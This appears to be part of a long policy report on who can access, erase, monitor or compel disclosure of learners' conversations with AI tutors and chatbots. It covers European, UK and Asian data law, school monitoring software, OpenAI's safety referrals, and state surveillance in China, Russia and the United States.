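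The right of access lets a learner ask for a copy of her data and an explanation of how the controller uses it and who receives it. The controller normally has one month to answer and can take two more for complicated requests. The copy should include the AI tutor's memory notes and summaries about her as well as the chats. She may have no other way to discover that the tutor has recorded her as "weak at algebra" or wrongly inferred that she has a learning difficulty.

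The right to erasure applies if the controller no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully or relied on consent that the learner has withdrawn. A separate ground covers data that an online service collected by relying on a child's consent, and the child can still use that ground as an adult. But the controller can refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty, a public task or a legal claim.

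Consent is a weak legal basis for collecting pupils' data when a school requires the software, because pupils can't easily refuse. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The families had consented, but the authority found the consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school.

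State schools therefore usually rely on their public task of providing education as their legal basis for using pupils' data. This is more honest than asking for consent when nobody can refuse, but it gives parents less control. Parents could withdraw genuine consent and ask for the data to be erased. Under the public-task basis, they can object, and the school has to stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A school could fairly keep a chat that was part of an assessed project, but it would struggle to justify keeping an unmarked conversation about a pupil's family.

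### The Austrian decisions on Microsoft 365 Education

An Austrian family tried to exercise these rights with a school, a ministry and Microsoft. The daughter's grammar school used Microsoft 365 Education, which includes Word, Teams and SharePoint. Her father asked for her data in August and October 2023 and received incomplete answers. In June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for her with Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025).

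Each party tried to limit its own responsibility. The public bodies described Microsoft as a processor that used some data for its own "legitimate business activities". Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was the processor and its American parent company only a subprocessor. In October 2025 the authority assigned the roles based on what each party had done.

| Body | Part in the software's use | Decision |
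|---|---|---|
| School | Chose Microsoft 365 Education in 2018 | Joint controller with the ministry |
| Education ministry | Negotiated the framework contract and made the software available | Joint controller with the school |
| Regional education board | Had no influence over it | Not responsible |
| Microsoft Corporation | Developed the product and used some data for its own purposes | Controller for those purposes |

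Austrian law divides data protection duties between schools and the ministry, but the authority held that the pupil could exercise her rights against either. Neither could excuse an incomplete answer by saying it had no access to some of the data. Microsoft had to help them get that data, even if it was only their processor.

Microsoft was also a controller because it used data for purposes such as internal reporting, "business modelling" and fighting fraud. The ministry's representatives couldn't explain what business modelling meant when the authority asked them at a hearing in January 2025. The authority had the impression that Microsoft hadn't given the ministry all the relevant information during contract negotiations. Microsoft dismissed the document listing these purposes as a customer-oriented marketing FAQ, but admitted using data for some of its own business activities.

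The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to provide the pupil's data and explain these terms clearly enough for a child. Microsoft also had to say whether it had passed her data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr, because their names appeared in logs from her account. The logs don't show that OpenAI received her schoolwork. The school and the ministry had ten weeks to give their own answers.

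The order on erasure was much narrower. The authority found nothing unlawful in processing data purely for school purposes, so it didn't order anyone to delete the pupil's documents or messages. It ordered the school, the ministry and Microsoft to check for data from cookies that the service didn't technically need, and to delete any they found. Microsoft hadn't obtained the required consent for those cookies.

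Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, according to noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026. That month the authority ruled on a second complaint and gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using unnecessary cookies to track the pupil. noyb (2026) reports that the school and the ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies before the complaints. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision.

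The cases concern office software, and a court could still change the result. But the reasoning applies equally to a school tutor whose supplier analyses chats for its own purposes, so a family could demand answers from that supplier directly.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act leaves the GDPR in place and doesn't create a separate right to delete chats. Its most useful addition for learners may be the requirement that companies providing general-purpose AI models in the EU publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies report whether they used people's prompts and other interactions with the model. A learner can therefore confirm that a company trains on user conversations, but she can't find out from the summary whether it used hers.

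The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that inferred boredom from a pupil's voice could break the ban, but one that inferred it from her typed answers probably wouldn't.

Some tutors may count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, for example because they evaluate what pupils have learned and use the result to steer their teaching. Providers of these systems, and the schools that use them, must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs help investigators find out why a system misjudged a pupil, but the requirement also gives companies a reason to keep some records longer. It doesn't necessarily cover the full text of every chat, so a careful company could log events and scores without keeping the conversation. The Act originally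 set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027.

### The UK children's code and product standards

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, with nearly the same rights. Children can consent to most online services from age 13. The UK also has a children's code with 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Companies should put children's best interests first, collect as little data as they can and use high-privacy settings by default. The code isn't a separate law, but the data protection regulator and the courts have to take it into account.

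The code covers a tutor or chatbot that children use through consumer accounts, even if the company designed it for adults. Whether it covers school-licensed accounts depends on what the company does with the data. According to the regulator's guidance, the code doesn't apply if the company acts only on the school's instructions and for the school's purposes. It can apply if the company also uses pupils' data, including their chats, for its own purposes, such as developing products.

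A pupil whose tutor follows the school's instructions exactly still has data protection rights, but she can't rely on the code's detailed standards for matters such as default settings and nudges, so the school has to demand equivalent protections itself. The audit of five AI tools by Atabey and colleagues suggests that even products covered by the code often fall short of its standards.

The Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI fill part of the gap in England. The department published them as "expectations" in January 2025 and revised them a year later. Under them, suppliers should explain clearly how they use personal data, assess the risks and identify a lawful basis before using it for commercial purposes such as model training. The standards don't forbid training, but they should stop a supplier from describing it only as improving its services.

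The standards also cover copyright, which gives pupils a separate form of control. A pupil generally owns the copyright in her original essay. Under the standards, suppliers shouldn't use such work to train commercial products without permission, which for a pupil under 18 includes permission from a parent or guardian. She keeps her copyright when a company de-identifies the essay, so this protection could still apply. However, copyright probably doesn't protect a short question about fractions.

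Schools can use the standards when choosing a product, but a parent can't sue a supplier merely for failing to meet them. She would have to rely on data protection law, copyright or the school's contract.

### China, India and South Korea

China, India and South Korea all require parental consent for younger children, but India treats everyone under 18 as a child.

| | China | India | South Korea |
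|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Personal Information Protection Law | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Personal Information Protection Act |
| Parent must consent for a child | Under 14 | Under 18 | Under 14 |
| Notable rule | Companies must audit their handling of minors' data every year | No tracking, behavioural monitoring or targeted advertising aimed at children | Companies must explain data use to younger children in language they can understand |

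China also regulates chats directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify a user. The word "unlawfully" leaves room for retention that another law permits or requires. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published stricter draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, companies would need separate consent to train on users' conversations, and guardians could ask for a child's chat history to be deleted. The draft rules might cover a companion-style tutor but probably not a plain maths tutor.

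India's ban on behavioural monitoring could be a problem for AI tutors, because a tutor has to monitor pupils to adapt to their mistakes. The 2025 rules exempt educational institutions that monitor pupils for teaching or safety. A school would qualify, but it is less clear whether a company selling a tutor to families would. The ban and most of the Act's other main duties are due to begin in May 2027 under the timetable published with the rules.

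South Korea allows companies to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics and scientific research, which can include industrial research. A tutoring company might rely on this to study pseudonymised chats. The law also removes the usual rights to access and delete data used this way, even though the chats can still identify a pupil.

### A request to erase a child's chats

Suppose a parent pays for a commercial AI tutor for her 12-year-old daughter. After the girl writes several messages about problems at home, the parent asks the company to erase all the chats. The table shows the parent's legal rights in each place, and who could make the same request if the girl were 15.

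| Place | Right to erase the 12-year-old's chats | Time to respond | What may remain | If she were 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The parent can order deletion under COPPA | No fixed number of days | De-identified text | No federal right; state law may help |
| EU | The parent can usually ask for her | One month, or up to three if complicated | Data needed for legal duties or claims; anonymous data | Often the girl herself, depending on national law |
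| UK | The parent can ask if the girl is too young to understand the right | One month, or up to three if complicated | As in the EU | Usually the girl herself |
| China | The parent can ask as guardian | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | Data that another law requires the company to keep | The parent can still ask |
| India | The parent can ask once the main duties begin in May 2027 | Up to 90 days for a complaint | Some data and logs for at least a year | The parent can still ask |
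| South Korea | The parent can ask as legal representative | 10 days | Data that other laws protect; pseudonymised research copies | The girl herself |

The British parent may need her daughter's agreement. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to exercise her own data rights, and elsewhere in the UK those rights depend on what the child understands. Requiring the child's agreement protects a girl who told the tutor something she didn't want her parent to read, but it could hinder a parent trying to remove an embarrassing record before it causes harm.

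If the school had supplied the tutor, the American parent would normally have to ask the school, because the company holds the chats under its contract with the school. A European parent would also start with the school, which could refuse to erase work it still needed to assess. She could ask the company directly about any use of the chats that the company had decided on itself, as the Austrian family did.

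The parent should also ask about copies held by the model provider. In Europe, the tutoring company must instruct its processors to delete them and, where practicable, tell other recipients about the erasure. COPPA defines deletion as making information impossible to retrieve in the normal course of business. That may allow inaccessible backup copies to remain for a time, but hiding a readable transcript from the girl's account wouldn't count as deletion.

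None of these laws clearly entitles the parent to have a model retrained without her daughter's chats. European data protection authorities have said that they can order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data, and the FTC obtained a similar remedy against Edmodo. But those powers belong to regulators and apply to unlawful conduct. If the company had trained the model lawfully, an ordinary deletion request would probably remove the stored chats and leave the model unchanged.

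A parent who wants to know what the company recorded should ask for a copy before asking for erasure. The Austrian authority followed the same sequence when it required the school, the ministry and Microsoft to delete the unnecessary cookie data only after giving the pupil full access.

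## Who watches learners' conversations at school and at the provider

Monitoring means reading or scanning conversations to act on what a learner wrote. It differs from storage, since a company can keep a chat for years without anyone opening it. It also differs from reviewing chats to improve a product, where the reviewer judges the AI's reply and takes no action regarding the learner.

Monitoring software can detect what students type even if no copy is saved. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that two students at a Florida arts school typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. The school was trying out a monitoring program called Lightspeed Alert, and someone took the students away about five minutes later.

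A learner's conversation can have three watchers: her school or university, monitoring software on a school device, and the company that provides the chatbot.

### What teachers and administrators can see

Microsoft and Oxford University Press have made opposite choices about whether teachers can read students' conversations with their AI study tools. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent*, a student's quiz results and conversation history are private, and teachers see them only if the student shares them. Microsoft's reason is that students practise more honestly if they don't fear that mistakes will affect their academic records. Oxford University Press lets instructors read every prompt and reply in the AI Study Assistant, which is part of its Oxford Insight courseware. It says nobody can link this text to an individual "outside the context of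 your course", which suggests that instructors can link it to individual students within the course.

An instructor could learn from these logs that half the class has misunderstood a chapter. She could also see who was still asking very basic questions the night before she marks their essays. A summary of common mistakes, without names, would show her what the class misunderstood without revealing who asked which questions.

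Microsoft's promise covers teachers but not administrators. The chats stay in the school's own section of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft doesn't rule out that the school's IT staff could search them there. "Private" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nobody at school could read a student's chats.

Universities that buy ChatGPT Edu describe their access to students' chats differently. At Duke, Belgaumi warns that an employee could lose their job for looking at student data without high-level approval. A student employee goes further in a Duke University blog post, assuring readers that nobody at Duke will look at their chats and that OpenAI has agreed not to access them for any purpose. Both assurances are doubtful, because Duke's approval rule implies that someone can look, and OpenAI reserves the right to run business customers' data through automated classifiers.

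The University of Colorado Boulder says its IT staff can't view conversations, but it publishes a list of the data they do collect. This includes each user's name, department, last active day, number of messages and rank among all users by messages sent. The university says the data is available for a rolling 90 days and is used to study adoption and fix faults. These figures don't show what a student asked, though a tutor who learned that a student was among the heaviest users on campus might draw conclusions about that student's essays.

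| Product | What teachers can see | What the institution can see |
|---|---|---|
| Study and Learn Agent | Only what the student shares | Microsoft doesn't specify |
| Oxford's AI Study Assistant | Every prompt and reply in their course | Oxford doesn't specify |
| ChatGPT Edu at Duke | No chats | Student data, with high-level approval |
| ChatGPT Edu at Colorado | No chats | Usage figures for each user; specific data through a legal process |

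### Software on school devices

Many American schools also pay a separate company to watch what pupils do online. Brookings, a think tank, cites one survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used some form of activity monitoring, and another in which 42% said the monitoring continued off campus.

Gaggle, one of the best-known companies, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how it works. Software scans what students search for or write on a school laptop at any hour, and on a personal device whenever they log in to a school account. If it detects a possible sign of suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the problem may be serious, and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask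 the police to check on the student.

With this kind of software, who can see a conversation depends on the device as well as the account. Suppose the girl with the *Of Mice and Men* essay writes about her father's drinking in her own ChatGPT account, but on a school laptop. Consumer terms still govern OpenAI's copy, but the school's monitoring software could read the message as she types it and keep a screenshot. Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?* advertises this ability and mentions alerts from more than 130 AI-related web domains in a year.

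Pupils without their own computer are less able to avoid monitoring. In a 2021 survey reported in THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021), 71% of teachers said their school monitored school-issued devices and 16% said it monitored personal ones.

Not all monitoring companies say they have people review flags, as Gaggle does. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, ten said they used AI to flag activity, and only six described a team of people who check the flags. Two said their own staff might contact the police at their discretion. These are the companies' own descriptions, so some may have reviewers they don't mention, or fewer than they imply.

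Lightspeed's chief of staff told Teen Vogue that the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to monitor their devices. The Act does require schools that receive certain federal funds to adopt a policy of monitoring minors' online activity. But it states that it doesn't require anyone to track an identifiable user's internet use, so a school could comply with much less than constant scanning of every pupil's chats.

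### Securly's analysis of 1.2 million conversations

Securly, another monitoring company, launched a tool in November 2025 that shows districts how their students use chatbots. It published totals from the tool in March 2026 in *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* and updated them in May in *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*. Most other research on students' use of AI relies on their survey answers, so a record of what they typed is valuable.

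| | December to 20 February | December to 17 April |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,196,304 | 2,252,476 |
| Districts | 1,312 | 1,454 |
| Students | 116,950 | 193,603 |
| Conversations with at least one deflection | 20% | 22% |
| Share of those about completing schoolwork | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| Prompts flagged for self-harm, violence or bullying | 24,174 | 47,429 |

A deflection happens when the software blocks or redirects a prompt because it breaks the district's rules. Nearly all the deflected conversations were attempts to get schoolwork done, and Securly's example is a multiple-choice question about Puritanism. The other categories, such as games, sexual content, firearms, gambling and drugs, together account for about 1% of all conversations. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that one in five interactions involved cheating,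 self-harm, bullying and other problems, which is accurate but makes the pupils sound worse than they were.

Securly's most alarming figure is that about 2% of prompts showed signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. The calculation seems to divide flagged prompts by the total number of conversations, which makes the rate too high because one conversation can contain many prompts. The flags also come only from schools that use an additional product, Securly Aware, while the total covers every district in the analysis, which makes the rate too low. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 2%.

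Securly also does not report how many flags were false alarms, how many dangerous messages the software missed or what schools did about the alerts. Its software flagged 2% of AI interactions, against 0.4% of web searches. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein it was too early to explain the gap, but said the company had spent years refining its system for searches and had only just begun with AI. Pupils may well confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, and a new system may also make more mistakes.

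Securly has a commercial interest in these results. Its sales page, *See how students are actually using AI*, tells districts they have almost no insight into pupils' use of AI and links to the data as proof. The company's own chatbot also had the lowest rate of flagged prompts in the March data, with one for every 1,000 conversations, compared with about 39 for ChatGPT and 16 for Gemini. Securly's chatbot might steer pupils away from dangerous topics, or pupils might avoid telling their troubles to a chatbot their school supplies. The schools and age groups using each product may also differ.

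The analysis is a secondary use of pupils' chats. Securly calls it a "byproduct" of data it collected under districts' policies, and says the data contained no personally identifiable information. But according to Klein, when two students wrote about suicide, Securly "unmasked" them and told their districts. So someone could trace a chat to a pupil, at least in the monitoring system, even if the published totals identify nobody. Securly's *2026 Student Safety and Wellness Trends Report* (2026) extends this reuse to 101.8 billion student activities. Few pupils using a school computer would have expected to contribute to a company's market research.

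### Crises, false alarms and arrests

Evidence of what happens after an alert comes mostly from local records and interviews. The table shows the figures Lurye and Bryan obtained for four districts using Gaggle. These figures cover everything the software scans, including emails and documents as well as chatbot conversations.

| District | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 incidents in ten months | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues; homework caused over 200 false alarms |
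| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment | More than 1,000 documents flagged for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence, with many false alarms |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state mental health law |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |

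The figure from Lawrence is the most useful because the officials who received the alerts also judged them. A third of the alerts apparently deserved attention, which may be an acceptable rate when lives are at stake, but it means staff looked into about 800 that were harmless. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". If Securly's flags were wrong as often as Gaggle's were in Lawrence, roughly 16,000 of the 24,174 prompts it flagged by February would be false alarms.

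Some of the alerts in these districts were useful. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls, and Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. An adult who learned in time could also have helped the two students Securly identified. One had asked a chatbot for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and the other had searched for the nerves in the wrist and forearm before asking an AI tool how to commit suicide.

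In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to involuntary hospitalisation, a figure that is harder to judge. It could mean that the software found many children in serious danger, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

Police have arrested at least one pupil over a question to a chatbot. In 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida allegedly asked ChatGPT "how to kill my friend" on a school device during class. According to NDTV's *How To Kill My Friend*, an alert from Gaggle reached a campus police officer, who detained him. He told police he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Gizmodo gives a similar account, though both outlets rely on local reports of what the police said. The school couldn't responsibly ignore the message, but a counsellor could have spoken to him first.

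In another case, Tennessee police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 over a racist joke about killing that she had typed to classmates on a school chat system. She spent the night in a cell, and her mother says that officers strip-searched her. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, likewise told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a law, a false alarm can reach the police before anyone has asked the child what she meant.

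Surveys measure the problem loosely, but they suggest that these cases aren't isolated. In an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, about a third of teachers knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of online activity the school tracked, District Administration reports. Several teachers may have been thinking of the same student. CDT (2023) also said that monitoring regularly led to discipline and to the outing of gay and transgender students. CDT's *Hand in hand*, which draws on 2025 surveys of 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 students, concludes that the harms persist.

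Monitoring can also expose private writing to people outside the school. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about Gaggle, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle had saved screenshots of whatever set off each alert, and anyone with the links could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but the links still work without one until then so that staff can respond quickly from their phones at night.

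### When OpenAI alerts parents or the police

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations even when no school is involved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that look for signs of violence and other rule-breaking. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues for fuller investigation.

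| What OpenAI finds | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|
| An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |
| Possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent, after human review |
| Violence serious enough to deactivate a linked teenager's account | The parent |
| Suicidal intent in general | Not automatically the police; ChatGPT directs the user to a helpline |

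The last row is based on CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, which says OpenAI treats self-harm differently to respect users' privacy. Parents can't read a linked teenager's chats, and an alert contains only what they need to protect the child. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that the alerts about deactivated accounts began in July 2026 and that OpenAI is working on alerts for temporary suspensions.

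Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users it believes are under 18 in a separate teen version, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. A parent receives alerts about a teenager's messages only if their accounts are linked. An alert could make matters worse if the parent is causing the teenager's distress. The girl's message about her father probably wouldn't trigger one, since it contains neither a threat nor a clear sign of acute distress.

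A mass shooting in Canada led to pressure on OpenAI to report more users. In June 2025 its software flagged an account that described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company banned the user but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

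Two weeks later OpenAI's policy chief, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. The attacker had also opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the attacker.

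OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. OpenAI makes the referrals voluntarily, so they don't require a court order or that the police already suspect someone.

It is hard to tell how well these referrals work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no total for earlier quarters and didn't say how many cases led to charges. OpenAI also didn't say how many involved teenagers. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing those numbers.

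Two cases involving adults show what can follow a referral. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and listed the places she went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The referral appears to have come in time to prevent an attack.

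In the other case, which is less settled, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan, discussed with ChatGPT, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without the chatbot's replies. Such an omission could matter to a learner too, because a pupil's violent sentence might be an answer to the tutor's question "What does your narrator do next?", and a police officer who saw only the pupil's messages wouldn't know that.

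### Safety and honest questions

The safety argument for monitoring is that children tell computers things they don't tell adults, and some of those children are in danger. A school that could have known a pupil was suicidal but chose not to look would find that choice hard to defend to her parents. The individual cases support this argument better than the statistics do. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring reduces suicide or violence in schools, and a 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Whether monitoring works remains uncertain, because a district can't easily count any deaths it prevents.

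Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor. A district with enough counsellors might reasonably buy the software, but one that cuts a counsellor to pay for it would get more warnings and have fewer people to act on them.

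The opposing argument is that pupils who know someone is watching stop asking honest questions. After learning about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told the reporters. A pupil who thinks her teacher will read the chat could be too scared to tell a tutor that she still doesn't know what a denominator is. Microsoft gives this risk as its reason for keeping Study and Learn chats from teachers.

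The fear of exposure has some basis. The Vancouver records may have outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher who did not know the school was testing Gaggle promised confidentiality for an assignment about mental health. The software then alerted officials to something a student had disclosed. The school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because it had damaged trust between students and adults.

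Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and none of it measures how monitoring changes what pupils ask an AI tutor. In Securly's data, thousands of pupils still type worrying things on monitored devices. Some may not know about the monitoring, which an education lawyer in Florida told Lurye is common. Others may want an adult to notice. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who used Gaggle to ask for help because they knew a staff member would read what they wrote.

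Monitoring pupils secretly doesn't solve the problem of deterrence. They may write more freely if they don't know about it, but they can't choose what to reveal, and they may trust the school less when they find out. Once they know, even a pupil in distress can switch to her own phone, which the school's software doesn't monitor. The Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they realise the software is flagging them.

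Schools could reduce the deterrent effect without giving up alerts. They could tell pupils what the software looks for, and have a trained person check each flag and send it to a counsellor first unless someone is in immediate danger. They could also keep ordinary tutoring chats away from the teachers who mark the work, because safety concerns justify showing a counsellor a message about suicide but not showing a maths teacher every wrong answer.

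## Government access and learners under heavy state surveillance

Governments can also obtain learners' conversations, usually by ordering a company to hand them over, which lawyers call compelled disclosure. In a democracy this mostly affects people under criminal investigation. The danger to an ordinary learner is much greater in a surveillance-heavy setting, which has four conditions:

1. Her account leads to her real identity.

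2. Someone holds the conversation record where the state can demand it.

3. Courts are too weak to refuse the demand, or the demand is secret.

4. The state punishes ordinary questions, such as why people protested or who fought in a war.

There is no publicly documented case of a government punishing a learner for a conversation it obtained from an AI tutor. The risk is inferred from what laws allow and from cases involving web searches, email accounts and general chatbots.

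### The conditions in three countries

| Condition | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real identity | Required for phone service, internet access and messaging | Required for phone numbers | No general rule, but school accounts usually carry real names |
| State access | Companies must assist police and security agencies | Registered services must store messages and provide them | Subpoenas and warrants |
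| Weak courts or secrecy | The duty to assist mentions neither a judge nor notice to the user | Security services need not show the company a court order | Judges approve warrants, but not administrative subpoenas; some national security orders are secret |
| Penalties for questions | Known chatbot cases concern what people published | Fines for knowingly seeking "extremist" material | None, but a foreign student's speech can affect her visa |

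Russia meets all four conditions. China has the identity checks, the access and the secrecy, but the known chatbot cases there don't involve private questions. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) describes one of the earliest cases, in which police detained a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to make up a story about a train crash. Chinese police have also detained people over remarks in private group chats, so a student there would have reason to worry about a private question too.

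The United States as a whole doesn't meet the definition of heavy state surveillance. A foreign student's situation there can come close, because her right to stay depends on officials who can demand account data without a judge's approval.

### How a chat differs from a search or a spoken question

A question asked aloud in class leaves no record unless someone reports it, while a web search leaves a few words that may not show why anyone typed them. That ambiguity mattered in the first prosecution under Russia's law against searching for "extremist" material, which took effect in September 2025. Meduza's *Russian officials are prosecuting their first case over an ‘illegal Internet search’* describes how Sergei Glukhikh, a medical student, looked up Ukraine's Azov Regiment and a pro-Kyiv paramilitary group on the bus to work. Within hours, federal agents summoned him to a police station,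 where he was questioned and his phone was searched.

Russia's law applies only to people who knowingly search for "extremist" content online. In November, a judge sent one man's case back to the police because officials hadn't shown malicious intent. A court still fined him the following month, though less than $40, according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling ‘Extremist’ Content* (2025).

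A tutoring conversation could have given the police much better evidence of intent. Tutors often ask learners what they think and why, so the record may contain a student's opinion of a war as well as her question about it. It may also contain months of earlier questions, which make brief curiosity look like a lasting interest.

The record could help a learner too, for example by showing that a teacher had set the topic. But innocent context doesn't always protect people. In June 2026, police in Sichuan punished a woman for posting a false story about a knife attack. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had written the story for her. Jiang (2026), in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, reports that the police released a screenshot of her prompts asking for a story that was "true and based on verifiable evidence". Jiang doesn't say whether the police got the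 prompts from ByteDance or from the woman's phone.

It is also unclear how the Russian authorities found out about Glukhikh's search. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) reports that her mobile provider told the FSB, Russia's security service. The provider denies this, and Meduza points out that a mobile provider can't read searches on an encrypted connection. The same encryption protects messages on their way to a chatbot. Police who want to read a learner's conversation are therefore more likely to get it from the company or the learner's device than from the mobile provider.

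### Warrants, security laws and local storage

OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena from American authorities for a ChatGPT user's account details, such as her name, email address and payment information, but requires a search warrant or its equivalent for her prompts, replies and files. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety. Authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and then for another 90. The preserved data includes any chats the user has deleted but OpenAI has not yet erased when the request arrives.

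Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, American courts can compel communications providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad.

China places broader duties on companies. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, as amended in October 2025 (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2026), requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are investigating crimes or protecting national security. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months. These logs may show when a student used a tutor without including what she asked.

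The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), deal more directly with conversations. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must keep the relevant records and report it to the authorities. It must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The rules forbid providers from passing on users' prompts unlawfully but don't stop them from answering a lawful police demand.

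Chinese AI tutors capable of influencing public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A university that builds a tutor only for its own students is probably exempt from these rules, though not from the Cybersecurity Law.

Since 2018, amendments to Russia's basic information law, the State Duma's *Об информации, информационных технологиях и о защите информации* (2006), have required online messaging services on an official register to store users' messages for up to six months and records about those messages for at least a year. The services must give both to the security agencies on request. In 2024, in *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that these duties violated the right to privacy. Whether an AI tutor has these duties depends partly on whether the regulator treats it as a messaging service.

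Laws that require companies to store data locally help domestic police, who then don't have to ask another government for it. China's Cybersecurity Law imposes this requirement only on operators of critical infrastructure, which may not include an ordinary homework app. Russia's personal data law applies more widely and requires companies to store Russian citizens' data in Russia.

A newer Russian law could bring more chatbots under domestic control. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that the government will list sectors in which organisations may use only "sovereign" or "national" models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these models must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The rules for developers of these models take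 effect on 1 March 2027. If the government adds education to the list, schools already using other models when the rules take effect could keep using them until September 2032, provided the data stays in Russia.

A government that supplies the tutor itself may not need to compel a company to hand over learners' conversations. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to give more than a million public-school pupils a tutor based on the chatbot Grok. El Salvador had been under a state of emergency, which suspends some legal rights, since March 2022. Whether officials can read pupils' chats depends on the contract and the software's settings. The announcement doesn't show that they can, but a ministry that is the customer is in a good position to ask for access.

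### Seized devices and watched networks

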